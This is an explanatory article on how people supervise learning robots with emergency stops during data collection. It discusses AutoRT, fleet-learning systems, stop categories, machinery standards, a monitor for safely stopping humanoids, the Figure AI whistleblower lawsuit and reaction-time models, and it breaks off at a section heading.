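# Human supervision with an off switch during robot data collection: what it shows about safety

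## How robots gather data with a human ready to stop them

In human supervision with an off switch, a robot acts by itself while a person, the supervisor, watches it and can halt it at once. Laboratories rely on this safety practice most when they collect data, because a robot that is still learning makes movements nobody has checked beforehand. A period of such watched action is called a supervised trial. The off switch is any control that halts the robot, and the most familiar kind is the emergency stop, usually a red button. A supervised trial that ends without an injury doesn't by itself show whether the robot behaved well or the supervisor stopped it in time.

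### Why robots need data from the real world

A robot's policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into movements. In current research it is often a large neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs the next short series of joint movements. Such a network depends on its training examples, and robotics is short of them. Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot* that the biggest language models learn from tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of words). People had already written much of that text for other reasons, but there is no similar supply of robot arm recordings. In *AutoRT*, a Google DeepMind paper, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) name the lack of data grounded in the physical world as a key obstacle to training general-purpose robots.

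Simulation supplies some of the missing data, but contact between a robot and the things it touches is hard to model accurately. A robot in a home or shop also encounters objects and rare failures that no fixed dataset covers. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats ordinary use of the robot as a source of further training data.

Robots collect data in episodes, each a recording of one attempt at a task. An episode contains the camera images, the joint positions and the movements the robot made, usually with a label for success or failure. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which describes 96 robots learning together, one episode of packing a phone into its box lasts two to three minutes and takes up 1.58 gigabytes.

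Laboratories obtain episodes in two main ways. One is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot directly, for instance through a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers, and the policy then learns to imitate the recorded movements. This is slow work, and a teleoperator described in the Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. The results can also be modest. *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues, 2024) reports that a policy trained on 250 demonstrations of folding a sock succeeded about 30% of the time. *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development* (Rudin, 2026) nevertheless calls human demonstration the dominant method of training physical AI systems. Rudin writes for Flexion, which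 is building an alternative and therefore has a commercial interest in criticizing teleoperation.

The other way to gather data is to let the robot attempt the task itself. In reinforcement learning, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training shifts the policy towards the actions that earned more. Wang and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the episode ends in success and 0 otherwise. A simpler variant keeps the robot's successful attempts and trains the policy to imitate them. Both methods require the robot to act on a policy that is not yet good. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, warn that such exploration can damage the robot or its surroundings, or injure people nearby. This risk is why a person stands by with an off switch.

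### Between remote control and full autonomy

Supervised trials fall between teleoperation, where a person decides every small movement, and full autonomy, where nobody needs to watch. *Robotic Supervised Autonomy* (Li, 2019) divides this range into four levels. At the first level, a person sets a goal and the robot adjusts itself to reach it, but doesn't adapt to changes around it. At the second, the robot carries out simple tasks, such as grasping an object, under continuous, intensive supervision. At the third, it can do specialist work but still needs somebody watching throughout. At the fourth, it is as reliable as a human expert and asks for help when it needs it. Most of the data collection described below is at the second level or on the border between the second and third.

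Supervising a robot involves several jobs that call for different abilities. Supervisors take control of the robot to demonstrate the task, and they reset the scene between episodes, for example by putting a cup back on the table. In some systems they reject bad tasks before the robot attempts them, and in many they label each episode a success or a failure. They also stop the robot when it starts to do something dangerous.

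Supervisors spend more of their day resetting the scene than an outsider might expect. Mirchandani and colleagues found that a reset procedure that fails even 1% of the time demands significant human effort, because someone must keep watch. In their trials, a robot hung an oven mitt on a hook, and about once in a hundred attempts the mitt lodged under the hook or fell out of reach. They tied a string to the mitt to deal with this. A person may therefore stand beside a robot all day for reasons that have little to do with danger, so their presence is weak evidence that they were watching for dangerous movements.

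Stopping also differs from the supervisor's other jobs in its timing. The supervisor rejects a task before the robot moves, resets the scene after the movement is over, and guides the robot by hand during a demonstration. Only a stop has to interrupt a movement that the supervisor didn't choose, before that movement does harm.

### AutoRT: 53 robots in four office buildings

AutoRT, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, is a well-documented example of robots gathering data with a human ready to stop them. Over seven months, 53 robots collected about 77,000 episodes in four buildings, with more than 20 robots running at once at the peak. (The public announcement, *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024), gives 52 robots and up to 20 at a time.) Each robot had one arm on a wheeled base and a camera on its head. They worked in offices, kitchens and cafeterias where people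 could walk about freely.

The system ran in a loop. A robot drove to a spot with objects in view, and a vision-language model, a network that describes images in words, listed what was there. A large language model then proposed tasks, such as picking up a sponge, under a list of rules that Ahn and colleagues call a robot constitution. The rules forbid injuring a human and exclude tasks that involve people, animals, sharp objects, electrical equipment or anything heavier than a book. In response to a second prompt, the language model reviewed its proposals and either chose a suitable way to carry out each one or rejected it with a reason. The robot tried one of the remaining tasks, and the software scored how much the attempt differed from earlier ones.

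The movements came from a script, teleoperation and RT-2, a learned policy that Google DeepMind had published the year before. The script was a short, hand-corrected routine that lowered the gripper to an object, closed the gripper and lifted it.

| Source of movements | Episodes | Share of total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted picking | 73,293 | 94.8% | 21% |
| Teleoperation | 3,060 | 4.0% | 82% |
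| RT-2 (learned policy) | 936 | 1.2% | 4.7% |

Most of the 77,000 episodes therefore came from one fixed picking routine. The learned policy, the hardest of the three to predict, ran 936 episodes, about 44 of which succeeded. Ahn and colleagues ran it less often because it did badly in unfamiliar rooms.

One person supervised three to five of the mobile robots. Stationary robots, which only used their arms, were easier to follow, so one person watched up to eight. The number of robots per person, called the supervision ratio, also governed the mix of episodes. With one person to three robots, the system chose teleoperation less than a third of the time so that it wouldn't need more human attention than was available. This implies that the same people divided their time between demonstrating tasks and watching robots. Supervisors also occasionally reset scenes by hand. In a side experiment,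 they rearranged furniture and objects between episodes to raise a diversity score that the robot read aloud.

Ahn and colleagues do not trust the written rules to keep people safe, and say that prompting a language model carries no guarantee that it will comply. They added conventional guardrails, many of which they describe as standard practice in robot learning:

- Every robot pauses if the force on its joints exceeds a threshold.
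- A physical emergency stop can disengage any robot immediately.
- At least one person keeps all the robots in line of sight, unless a barricade closes off the workspace.
- Staff remove objects that a robot could not handle safely before collection starts.
- Before a demonstration, the teleoperator checks that the proposed task makes sense.

The software also confined each robot to a marked-out region. Two of the listed measures cover less than they seem to. The teleoperator's check applied only to teleoperated episodes, which were 4% of the total. Because of the exception for barricades, some robots may have run with nobody watching them, and Ahn and colleagues do not say how many episodes ran this way.

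The paper includes a test of people catching errors. Ahn and colleagues labelled all 259 tasks that the language model had proposed for 64 scenes and judged 31 unsuitable. When the model reviewed its own proposals, it rejected 17 of these 31 (55%), along with 28 acceptable tasks. The 14 unsuitable tasks that passed its review had all been proposed for teleoperation, where the prompt demanded complex and creative tasks and forbade boring ones, and the teleoperators rejected all 14.

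That is a good result for human screening, but it is narrower than it may sound, because "unsuitable" covers both tasks the robot could not do and tasks it should not do, with no breakdown between them. A later survey, *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026), describes all 31 as unsafe proposals, which goes further than the original. A separate test used deliberately awkward scenes containing sharp items, lifelike toy animals and people. With a prompt designed to elicit unsafe proposals, the review step rejected 34 of 36 bad tasks with the written rules and 4 of 36 without them.

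The 14 rejections were all of written instructions. A teleoperator who turns down "use the scissors to open a package" reads the text while the arm is still and can take as long as needed to decide. Stopping an arm that has already begun to swing towards somebody's hand is a different task, and the rejections are no evidence of how well a teleoperator can do it.

Judging the system's safety would require knowing how often supervisors pressed the emergency stop, how often the force limit tripped, how close the close calls were and how quickly people reacted. Ahn and colleagues report none of these in the main text or the appendices. They give success rates, diversity scores and hours collected per day. Google DeepMind said in its announcement that the system "safely orchestrated" the robots. That may be true, but the published record doesn't show whether supervisors pressed the button every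 afternoon or never in seven months.

### Supervision in 2025 and 2026

University of Illinois laboratory instructions follow the traditional rule for a single robot, which is that anyone running new code should watch the robot with a hand on the emergency stop. Everybody nearby should also stay alert and leave their headphones off. The university's *Robotics Safety* page adds that the controls should be outside the hazardous area with a clear view of the robot, and that emergency stops must be easy to reach. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* suggests a spotter, a second person who assists the operator, when the work calls for one.

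Having one person ready to stop each robot becomes expensive once there are dozens of robots, so recent research has looked for ways to let each person supervise more of them. In *HELP*, a system from the Shanghai AI Laboratory (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervise twelve robots and divide the jobs between them. A floor operator walks among the robots, watches them, resets the scenes and carries a portable Bluetooth keyboard. When a robot is about to fail, the floor operator presses a key that makes it drop its queued movements and wait. A teleoperator at a virtual-reality console elsewhere then steers the robot out of trouble. Zhai and colleagues report that a skilled teleoperator can need weeks or months of training, so they leave the walking and resetting to the floor operator.

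HELP's software locks the robot during a reset so that the floor operator can reach into its workspace. The floor operator presses a key to request a takeover, and the request travels to the robot over Bluetooth and a computer network, unlike the signal from a wired emergency stop. The key press is mainly meant to produce better training data, because the floor operator learns where the policy tends to fail and calls for help at the most instructive moments. Zhai and colleagues also use these requests to train a second model that predicts when a takeover is needed, so the software can call the teleoperator as well. They measure success rate, tasks completed per hour, and how far failed attempts got.

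*Learning from Fleet Experience* goes further and uses no demonstrations after the policy's initial training. Its 96 AgiBot G2 robots practised on their own for a working day, from 10:37 to 18:30, while operators labelled outcomes, reset scenes and monitored safety. The robots stopped between noon and one o'clock because the operators were at lunch, so the schedule still depended on people being there. Labelling alone must have kept the operators busy, since each robot delivered a labelled episode about every four minutes, or roughly 24 a minute across the fleet when every robot was running.

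This work reports breakdowns unusually openly. A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, 22 of the 96 robots were affected, and faults took up 1.3% of total robot time. Typical causes were a lost network connection, a low battery or a joint that had reached its limit. These figures show how often equipment problems took a robot out of the fleet, which is different from how often an operator halted a healthy robot because it was moving towards a colleague.

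Wang and colleagues, most of them affiliated with AgiBot, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, from restocking grocery shelves to brewing tea. People could intervene while the robots worked, and their interventions went into the same pool of training data as the robots' own attempts. The robots' shared policy succeeded 95% of the time on average. *SOP* (2026), a paper on an earlier system of this kind, claims the first online training of a general-purpose policy on several tasks at once across a fleet of physical robots.

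Other groups have changed the switch or the systems around it. In *HATS* (2026), a person works alongside two software-controlled assisting arms and commands them by voice. Speech recognition runs continuously, and the word "stop" halts both arms, returns them to their starting positions and clears any waiting tasks. A spoken command leaves the operator's hands free, but it works only if the software recognizes the word, and the arms move again after halting to return to their starting positions. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) describes a dashboard that shows the state of the emergency stop next to the battery level and camera feeds. Recording cannot begin until the room, the robot and the sensors meet set conditions.

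Another approach removes some of the danger in advance. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) recorded the movements of a real humanoid while an augmented-reality headset laid a virtual environment over the scene. The software registered collisions with virtual obstacles, so the robot could collide without hitting anything solid. The supervisor had fewer hazards to guard against during these 40 real recordings than in an ordinary trial.

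Humanoid training has become an industry. People's Daily Online's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) describes a centre in the city where 40 trainers produce more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, or about 500 each. Xinhua's *A glimpse of embodied intelligence robot data and training base in Beijing* (2026) reports that more than 120 robot models train at the Beijing base in over 30 settings. These figures measure output, not how closely anyone watches the robots or how often a person has to step in.

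*Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) names four kinds of interruption during data collection: the policy may abort its own attempt, an automatic safety system may intervene, a person may press the emergency stop, or the equipment may fail. The survey recommends recording them separately because each means something different for training. The distinction also matters for safety. A month without an emergency stop is much less reassuring if the automatic force limits tripped every hour than if they never tripped.

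## What the off switch does, and when stopping is itself dangerous

Depending on the design, pressing a stop button may cut power to the motors at once, brake the robot before cutting power, or hold the robot in position under power. Some stop controls also activate without anyone pressing anything.

### Emergency stops, protective stops and enabling devices

The international standard *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action starts. It is meant to avert or reduce harm to people, the machine or work in progress. It must be available at all times and override the machine's other functions. The machine then stays stopped until someone resets the control by hand, and the reset itself must not restart the machine. Each button covers a predetermined section of the machinery, so a supervisor in a room with twenty robots needs to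 know which robots each button stops.

A protective stop usually starts automatically. A sensor detects that a person has crossed a light beam, or that a joint has met unexpected resistance, and the safety system halts the motion. The robot keeps its place in its program, so work can resume easily. AutoRT's limit on joint forces worked this way. People who run factories expect protective stops to be fairly frequent and emergency stops to be rare.

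An enabling device is a spring-loaded switch that the operator holds, often on the handheld panel that controls an industrial arm. The robot can move only while the switch is in its middle position. Letting go stops the robot. Squeezing hard also stops it, because a startled person may clench a hand instead of opening it. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, calls for this kind of switch when someone works close to a robot under manual control, with the robot normally moving at no more than 250 millimetres per second.

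| Control | What starts the stop | What happens if the supervisor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person presses a button | The robot keeps moving |
| Protective stop | Usually a sensor or a monitored limit | The robot stops if the sensor registers the danger |
| Enabling device | The operator lets go or squeezes hard | The robot moves only while the operator holds the switch |

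If a supervisor faints, trips or walks away, the robot stops if they were holding an enabling device, but not if they were relying on a button. An enabling device can't detect inattention, though, because a daydreaming supervisor can keep holding it.

Holding a switch for a whole shift is tiring, and it limits each person to one robot, whereas AutoRT's supervisors each watched several. Large-scale data collection therefore tends to rely on a stop button instead.

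### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

ISO 13850 refers readers to another standard, IEC 60204-1, for the electrical side of the emergency stop. IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the motors' power:

- **Category 0:** the control cuts power to the motors at once, and brakes or friction bring the machine to rest.
- **Category 1:** the motors bring the machine to a controlled halt, and the control then cuts their power.
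- **Category 2:** the motors bring the machine to a controlled halt and keep their power, so they can go on holding its position.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1. A protective stop may also be category 2, if a safety function checks that the robot stays still.

A category 0 stop depends on the least equipment. It cuts power to the motors even if the policy is wrong or the computer running it has crashed. Without power, the motors can no longer steer, so a fast-moving arm may swing off its planned path while the brakes take hold. A category 1 stop keeps the movement under control for longer, but the drives and their controller must keep working until the robot is at rest.

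### Why the emergency stop is a backup

ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing the risks of machinery, sets an order for protective measures. Designers first remove what hazards they can from the machine itself, for example by choosing a lighter arm or weaker motors, or by closing gaps that could trap a finger. They then control the remaining hazards with guards and protective devices, such as a fence or a light curtain that halts the robot when someone walks through. Finally, they provide information for users, including warnings and instructions.

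This order reflects how much each measure depends on people behaving as expected. A weak motor can't hit anyone hard, whatever the person beside it does, while a warning protects only people who read and follow it.

ISO 12100 classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure rather than one of the main steps, alongside ways of freeing trapped people, and the catalogue entry for ISO 13850 also describes it as complementary to other protection. An emergency stop helps only after a danger has arisen and someone has noticed it, decided to act and reached the control. Even a person who is expecting trouble needs time to react, whereas a fence protects people without anyone having to respond. ISO 13850 exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and a machine whose harmful movement ends before anyone could respond is an obvious candidate.

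Supervised trials can reverse the usual order of protective measures. If people share the floor with a robot running an untested policy, and nothing limits its speed or force, the emergency stop button becomes the main protection. A laboratory can follow all of ISO 13850's rules for the button and still rely on it for protection that, under the standards, should come from other measures.

### What standards and law now require

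ISO revised ISO 10218 in 2025, for the first time since 2011. One part covers the robot and the other covers the whole installation, including the tool, the task and the surrounding space. The revision incorporates earlier guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace, makes the reliability requirements for safety functions more explicit and adds cybersecurity requirements. It also refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because an arm that is safe around people can become dangerous when it holds a knife. Where ISO 10218 differs from a general standard such as ISO 13850, ISO 10218 takes precedence because it is specific to the machine.

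ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, so it doesn't apply to a humanoid in somebody's home. Its rules on stopping also suit an arm bolted to the floor better than a robot that has to balance. Both kinds of emergency stop end with unpowered motors, and a standing humanoid without motor power falls over. Holding it upright would be a category 2 stop, which the existing rule does not accept as an emergency stop. The robot could sit or kneel before the power goes off, but that takes time and working motors. In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels.

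The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Both laws treat the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. Both also require it to halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Stopping quickly and avoiding new risks can conflict on a walking robot, because the quickest stop may make it fall.

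The regulation adds rules for machines whose behaviour evolves through learning. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. An independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. It is debatable whether this covers a neural network that stops learning before the product goes on sale.

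The regulation exempts machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. A one-off prototype fits that description more easily than a mass-produced arm bought by a university. A manufacturer that follows ISO 13850 is presumed to meet the directive's rule on emergency stops, but the British edition, BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2015), warns that compliance cannot confer immunity from legal obligations.

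### When standing still is not safe

An off switch should leave the robot in what engineers call a safe state, a condition the robot can reach and stay in without causing harm. Standing still without power is a safe state for many machines, but whether it is safe for a robot depends on what the robot was doing when the stop began.

An arm holding a heavy object overhead uses its motors to resist gravity. When the power goes off, most industrial arms clamp their joints with spring-loaded brakes, although an arm can sag a little before the brakes grip. These brakes don't secure the object in the gripper, so a vacuum gripper that loses suction, or an electric gripper that relaxes, may drop it on someone below. Designers can prevent this with a gripper that stays closed when it loses power.

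If an arm is pressing a person against a wall, the same brakes can keep the person pinned after the robot has stopped, because they lock the arm in place. A gripper that stays closed without power, which keeps it from dropping a heavy object, can also keep a hand trapped. The stop remains in effect until someone resets it, so rescuers may have to release the brakes or push the arm away by hand. ISO 13850 therefore requires that the emergency stop not impair functions for releasing trapped people, and ISO 10218 requires that people be able to move a robot's joints without motor power. An automatic retreat, like the one that follows the spoken word "stop" in *HATS*, could free the person or drag them along, depending on where they are.

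Cutting power to a walking humanoid in the middle of a step is dangerous because, according to *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, the robot inevitably falls and may hit other things on the way down. Its emergency stop therefore has to start a fallback controller, a separate program that keeps the robot balanced and brings it into a stable pose. This kind of stop depends on working sensors, computers and motors, and a fault in one of these may be why somebody pressed the button.

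### Measuring whether a humanoid can stop safely

The March 2026 study, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, turns this problem into a quantity that a computer can estimate. For any state *x*, meaning the robot's posture and motion at one instant, the study defines stoppability as a probability:

V(*x*) = Pr(the robot reaches the stable pose within a time limit, and stays safe until then, given that the stop begins in *x*)

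The robot stays safe if it doesn't fall, hit anything it shouldn't touch or exceed its joint limits. A state *x* is stoppable if V(*x*) is at least a chosen threshold, α. The set of all stoppable states is the safe-stoppable envelope.

Whether a robot can be stopped safely from a given posture depends on the fallback controller as well as on the robot. In the experiments, a Unitree G1 humanoid took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and put it down. The fallback controller brought the robot to an upright stance with both arms in a set position. The controller had been trained to reach that stance but had no information about the surroundings, so it could move an arm into the cart while keeping the robot balanced.

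Testing whether a state is stoppable requires carrying out the whole stop. Doing this thousands of times on hardware would break robots, and nobody can place a physical humanoid in the middle of a step, so the researchers used a simulator. They copied a state into it and started the fallback controller. They labelled the state safe if the simulated robot reached the stable pose without incident, and unsafe if it fell or collided with anything. For the real-robot experiments, they replayed states recorded on a physical G1.

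A neural network, the monitor, then learned to predict these labels. Each label is a yes or no from a single simulated stop, but over many similar states, training pushes the network's output towards the probability that a stop succeeds. The researchers considered one run per state enough because the outcomes hardly varied. Most unsafe stops happened while the legs stood still and the upper body hit something.

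The researchers trained the monitor in rounds to save labelling effort, starting with three recordings of the task and adding three more in each round. After each round, they checked where the monitor's errors were largest, then sampled states densely from the same stretches of the new recordings and thinly from the rest. They compared this method with uniform sampling, which takes states at regular intervals throughout.

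| States tested | Sampling | Recordings | Labelled states | Safe states recognized | Unsafe states recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Targeted | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulated | Uniform | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulated | Uniform | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| From the real robot | Targeted | 33 | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| From the real robot | Uniform | 20 | 4,169 | 82.2% | 88.7% |
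| From the real robot | Uniform | 33 | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

In simulation, targeted sampling came close to the best result with about 42% fewer labelled states. This matters more for the effort of training than for the robot's safety. On states from the real robot, the two methods differed by less than one percentage point in recognizing unsafe states when both used the same 33 recordings. The real-robot test set contained only five recordings, too few to conclude much from such a small difference.

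The paper describes failed stops as rare, but for this task and controller, about 28% of the uniformly sampled simulated states and about 35% of those from the real robot were unsafe, meaning that a stop at that moment would have led to a fall or a collision. Any collision counted, however light, so these shares aren't injury rates. Still, pressing the button on a humanoid can easily cause a new accident.

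Over one complete run, the monitor rated steady walking as safe to interrupt. Its warnings that stopping would be dangerous clustered where the robot picked up or put down the object. The fallback controller could handle an interrupted walk, but it could not account for the cart.

Changing the robot's joint damping and motor settings barely affected the monitor. Higher friction raised the share of unsafe states from 30.5% to 36.8%, and the monitor recognized only 74.7% of them, down from 88.8%. The researchers explain that the feet normally slip a little during a hard stop, but on a floor with more grip they don't, and the robot tips over the edge of its foot. A monitor that works in one room may therefore miss many failures in another with a different floor.

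A more cautious decision threshold misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms. In one simulated test, the most cautious setting recognized 99.4% of unsafe states but only 62% of safe ones, while the least cautious recognized 81.5% of unsafe states and 98.9% of safe ones. The paper argues from the cautious result that the monitor meets safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2), a reliability grade for safety functions. For a function that seldom has to act, SIL 2 allows between one failure in 100 demands and one in 1,000.

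That argument is weak. The 99.4% comes from simulation, and on data from the real robot the monitor missed about one in 17 unsafe states. A safety integrity level also covers hardware faults and how engineers developed and checked the system, which a classification score doesn't measure. For a function that works continuously, as this monitor would, the level depends on the number of dangerous failures per hour.

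Even the 94.1% result for the real robot measures agreement with a simulator, because the states came from a physical G1 but their labels came from simulated stops. It doesn't show how often a physical robot would have stopped safely. The same monitor wrongly flagged 30% of the safe states. If 350 of every 1,000 states were unsafe, roughly as in its training data, it would miss about 21 unsafe states and raise about 195 false alarms. The paper acknowledges that a cautious monitor intervenes often, and that the method depends on the quality of the simulation and on how well the sampled scenarios represent real use. All the results come from one task in a known environment.

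The researchers see two uses for such a monitor, although they leave connecting it to the robot's switching logic for later. First, it could trigger a stop automatically before the robot reaches a state from which stopping is unsafe. It would have to act early, because a stop that begins outside the envelope is likely to fail by definition. They suggest adding recovery policies that steer the robot back into the envelope before it stops. Second, the monitor could discourage a badly timed stop, but this is hard to reconcile with ISO 13850, under which the emergency stop overrides all other functions. A humanoid that delays stopping may avoid a fall, but it keeps moving after someone has pressed the button, possibly towards the person they wanted to protect.

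### The lawsuit against Figure AI

A recent lawsuit over a dismissal raises the question of whether a company developing humanoids had a dependable emergency stop at all. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Figure is developing general-purpose humanoids for workplaces and homes. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his central claim, that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. His claims are allegations. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports that Figure told CNBC it dismissed him for poor performance and called his claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court."

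Accounts of the complaint differ on what happened to the emergency stop. In Gizmodo's version, Gruendel pushed for a stop button to protect employees who worked near the robots, and Figure cooperated at first, then more or less abandoned the effort. *'Skull-Cracking Force'* (Kalil, 2025), a personal blog post, lists the removal of an emergency-stop certification. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), by the law firm DDG, mentions a recommendation to maintain a certified emergency stop and a later warning that certification work had ended. Dropping certification is different from removing the button, which may still work without it. But certification is evidence that the stop meets a recognized standard, so without it the people standing beside the robot would have less reason to rely on the button.

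Gruendel also alleges that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessment, and that Figure later had no system for tracking near misses. The complaint describes a malfunctioning robot that punched a refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (about 6 millimetres) deep in the steel door and narrowly missing the employee next to it. Kalil reports another allegation that a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. In impact tests in July 2025, according to the suit, the robot struck with twenty times the force that causes pain. Gruendel calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

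If the refrigerator incident happened as described, a record of injuries would not include it. The company would have needed a log of near misses to see how close the robot came to injuring someone. An emergency stop might not have helped, because a person within reach of a sudden punch has almost no time to press it. Gruendel reportedly urged the chief engineer to move staff away from the robots, a precaution that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction time.

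The timing gives Gruendel's account of the dismissal some support. He had received a raise of $10,000 a year and a favourable review in July, and Figure fired him on 2 September. According to the complaint, the company attributed the dismissal to a change of business direction, but it later gave CNBC a different reason. DDG notes that California law presumes retaliation when a dismissal follows within 90 days of a protected complaint, although employers can rebut this. However, Kalil quotes a post from 30 June in which Gruendel praised the company's "safety-forward approach," though he was writing about its battery. Neither the raise nor the post shows whether the robots were dangerous.

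Figure had not filed a response in court when Kalil wrote. DDG's account of 3 December 2025, the latest of these, describes the complaint and the damages Gruendel is seeking but reports no ruling on any of the claims.

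## How quickly a prepared person can stop a robot

When a robot arm swings towards someone, the supervisor has to notice the movement, judge it dangerous and get a hand to the button. The intervention is timely only if the robot then comes to rest before contact. *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor* (Etherton, 1987) counts five stages, because it separates the time the robot's controller takes to react from the time its brakes take to work.

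Most of the experiments on this question date from the 1980s, and the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) sponsored or carried out several of them. The researchers were mainly worried about technicians who had to work within reach of the robot's arm. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) reports that in 27 of 36 robot-related injuries in Sweden, the injured person was adjusting, repairing or programming the machine. Such technicians often held the stop control themselves. A supervisor in a trial may be guarding someone else from across the room, but has to go through the same stages to stop the robot.

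### A model of the supervisor's response

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divide the human part of the response into three times:

T = Tp + Td + Tm

Tp is the time it takes to perceive the movement, Td the time to decide whether it is dangerous, and Tm the time to move a hand to the button. If the robot starts at distance d from a person and approaches at a steady speed v, it makes contact after d/v. (The paper prints this fraction upside down, as v/d.) The total risk, given that a dangerous movement has begun, is then:

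P(risk) = P(late response) + P(wrong decision)

A response is late if T is at least d/v. A wrong decision means the supervisor had enough time but mistook the movement for a safe one and didn't press the off switch. Both can't happen on the same movement, so their probabilities add. Risk here covers any unwanted contact, from a harmless touch to a serious injury.

The model doesn't account for how the robot itself stops. If we include Etherton's last two stages, an intervention is timely if vT + s is less than d, where s is the distance the robot travels after the press.

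Helander and Karwan (1987), in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, give a longer version with a formula for each part. Perception usually takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, and longer when the movement is hard to see:

Tp = Ip + Kp × e^−(λ − δ)

In this formula, λ measures how easy the movement is to see, which depends on the arm's speed, size, direction and contrast with the background, and on what else the person is doing. Below the threshold δ, nobody could be expected to notice the movement, for example because they have their back to the robot. Ip is the shortest possible perception time, perhaps 50 milliseconds, and Kp is the extra time perception takes at the threshold. If Ip is 50 milliseconds and perception takes 300 milliseconds at the threshold, Kp is 250 milliseconds.

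For the hand, they use a version of Fitts' law, which relates the time of a reach to its length and to the size of the target:

Tm = Im × log2(D/S + 0.5)

D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the size of the button, and Im is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. If a supervisor's hand is 30 centimetres from a 4-centimetre button, D/S is 7.5, so the logarithm is 3 and the reach takes 210 to 360 milliseconds. Keeping a hand on the emergency stop, as the University of Illinois instructions require, removes nearly all of this time.

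The formula assumes that the button is within reach. Helander and Karwan visited a factory where arc-welding robots made steel frames for computer cabinets, and found that an operator cleaning the welding tip couldn't reach the emergency stop. Operators did this job close to the arm about 30 times a day.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

To estimate the chance of a wrong decision, Helander and colleagues turn to signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from a noisy background. In a supervised trial, the signal is a dangerous movement and the noise is the robot's ordinary movement. Some safe movements look alarming and some dangerous ones look ordinary at first, so supervisors need a threshold, called the criterion, for how alarming a movement must look before they press. Each movement then has one of four outcomes:

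| | Supervisor presses | Supervisor does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous movement | Hit | Miss |
| Safe movement | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

In signal detection theory, a hit is a correct press of the button. The theory has separate measures for how well a person can distinguish dangerous movements from safe ones and how willing they are to press. The first measure, d′, is the gap between the average safe movement and the average dangerous one, in standard deviations. Better lighting or training can widen the gap. Changing the second, called the criterion, leaves d′ unchanged and only trades misses against false alarms.

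The best criterion depends on how common danger is and on what each outcome costs:

β = ((1 − p)/p) × g

Here p is the share of movements that are dangerous, and the ratio g compares the stakes in safe movements with those in dangerous ones. The numerator of g is the value of letting a safe movement continue plus the loss from a needless stop, and its denominator is the value of a correct stop plus the loss from a miss. The supervisor should press the off switch when what they see is at least β times as likely during a dangerous movement as during a safe one.

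An ideal supervisor misses more dangerous movements when restarting the robot is more disruptive. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one movement in 1,000 is dangerous and the stakes are 1,000 times higher in a dangerous movement than in a safe one. β is then about 1. If d′ is 3 and both kinds of movement follow a bell curve, the ideal supervisor misses about 7% of dangerous movements and needlessly stops about 7% of safe ones. If needless stops become ten times as disruptive, β rises to 10. Needless stops then fall to about 1% of safe movements, but misses rise to 23% of dangerous ones, although the supervisor can distinguish the two as well as before.

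Helander and colleagues warn of this effect in factories, where pressure to keep the line moving can push the criterion too high. Robot learning has similar pressures, because resetting after a stop takes time and the stop may spoil a whole episode. A high criterion can also delay the press, because evidence of danger usually grows as an arm gets closer to someone, and a supervisor who wants to be surer has to wait longer. The 1987 formulas don't include this delay, because Helander and Karwan treat decision time as a constant for each person.

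People also tend to adjust their criterion less than they should in theory, so they press too readily when the ideal β is well above 1 and not readily enough when it is below 1 because a miss would be disastrous. Managers can influence the criterion through instructions and feedback, for instance by never complaining about a false alarm.

### Experiments with unexpected movements

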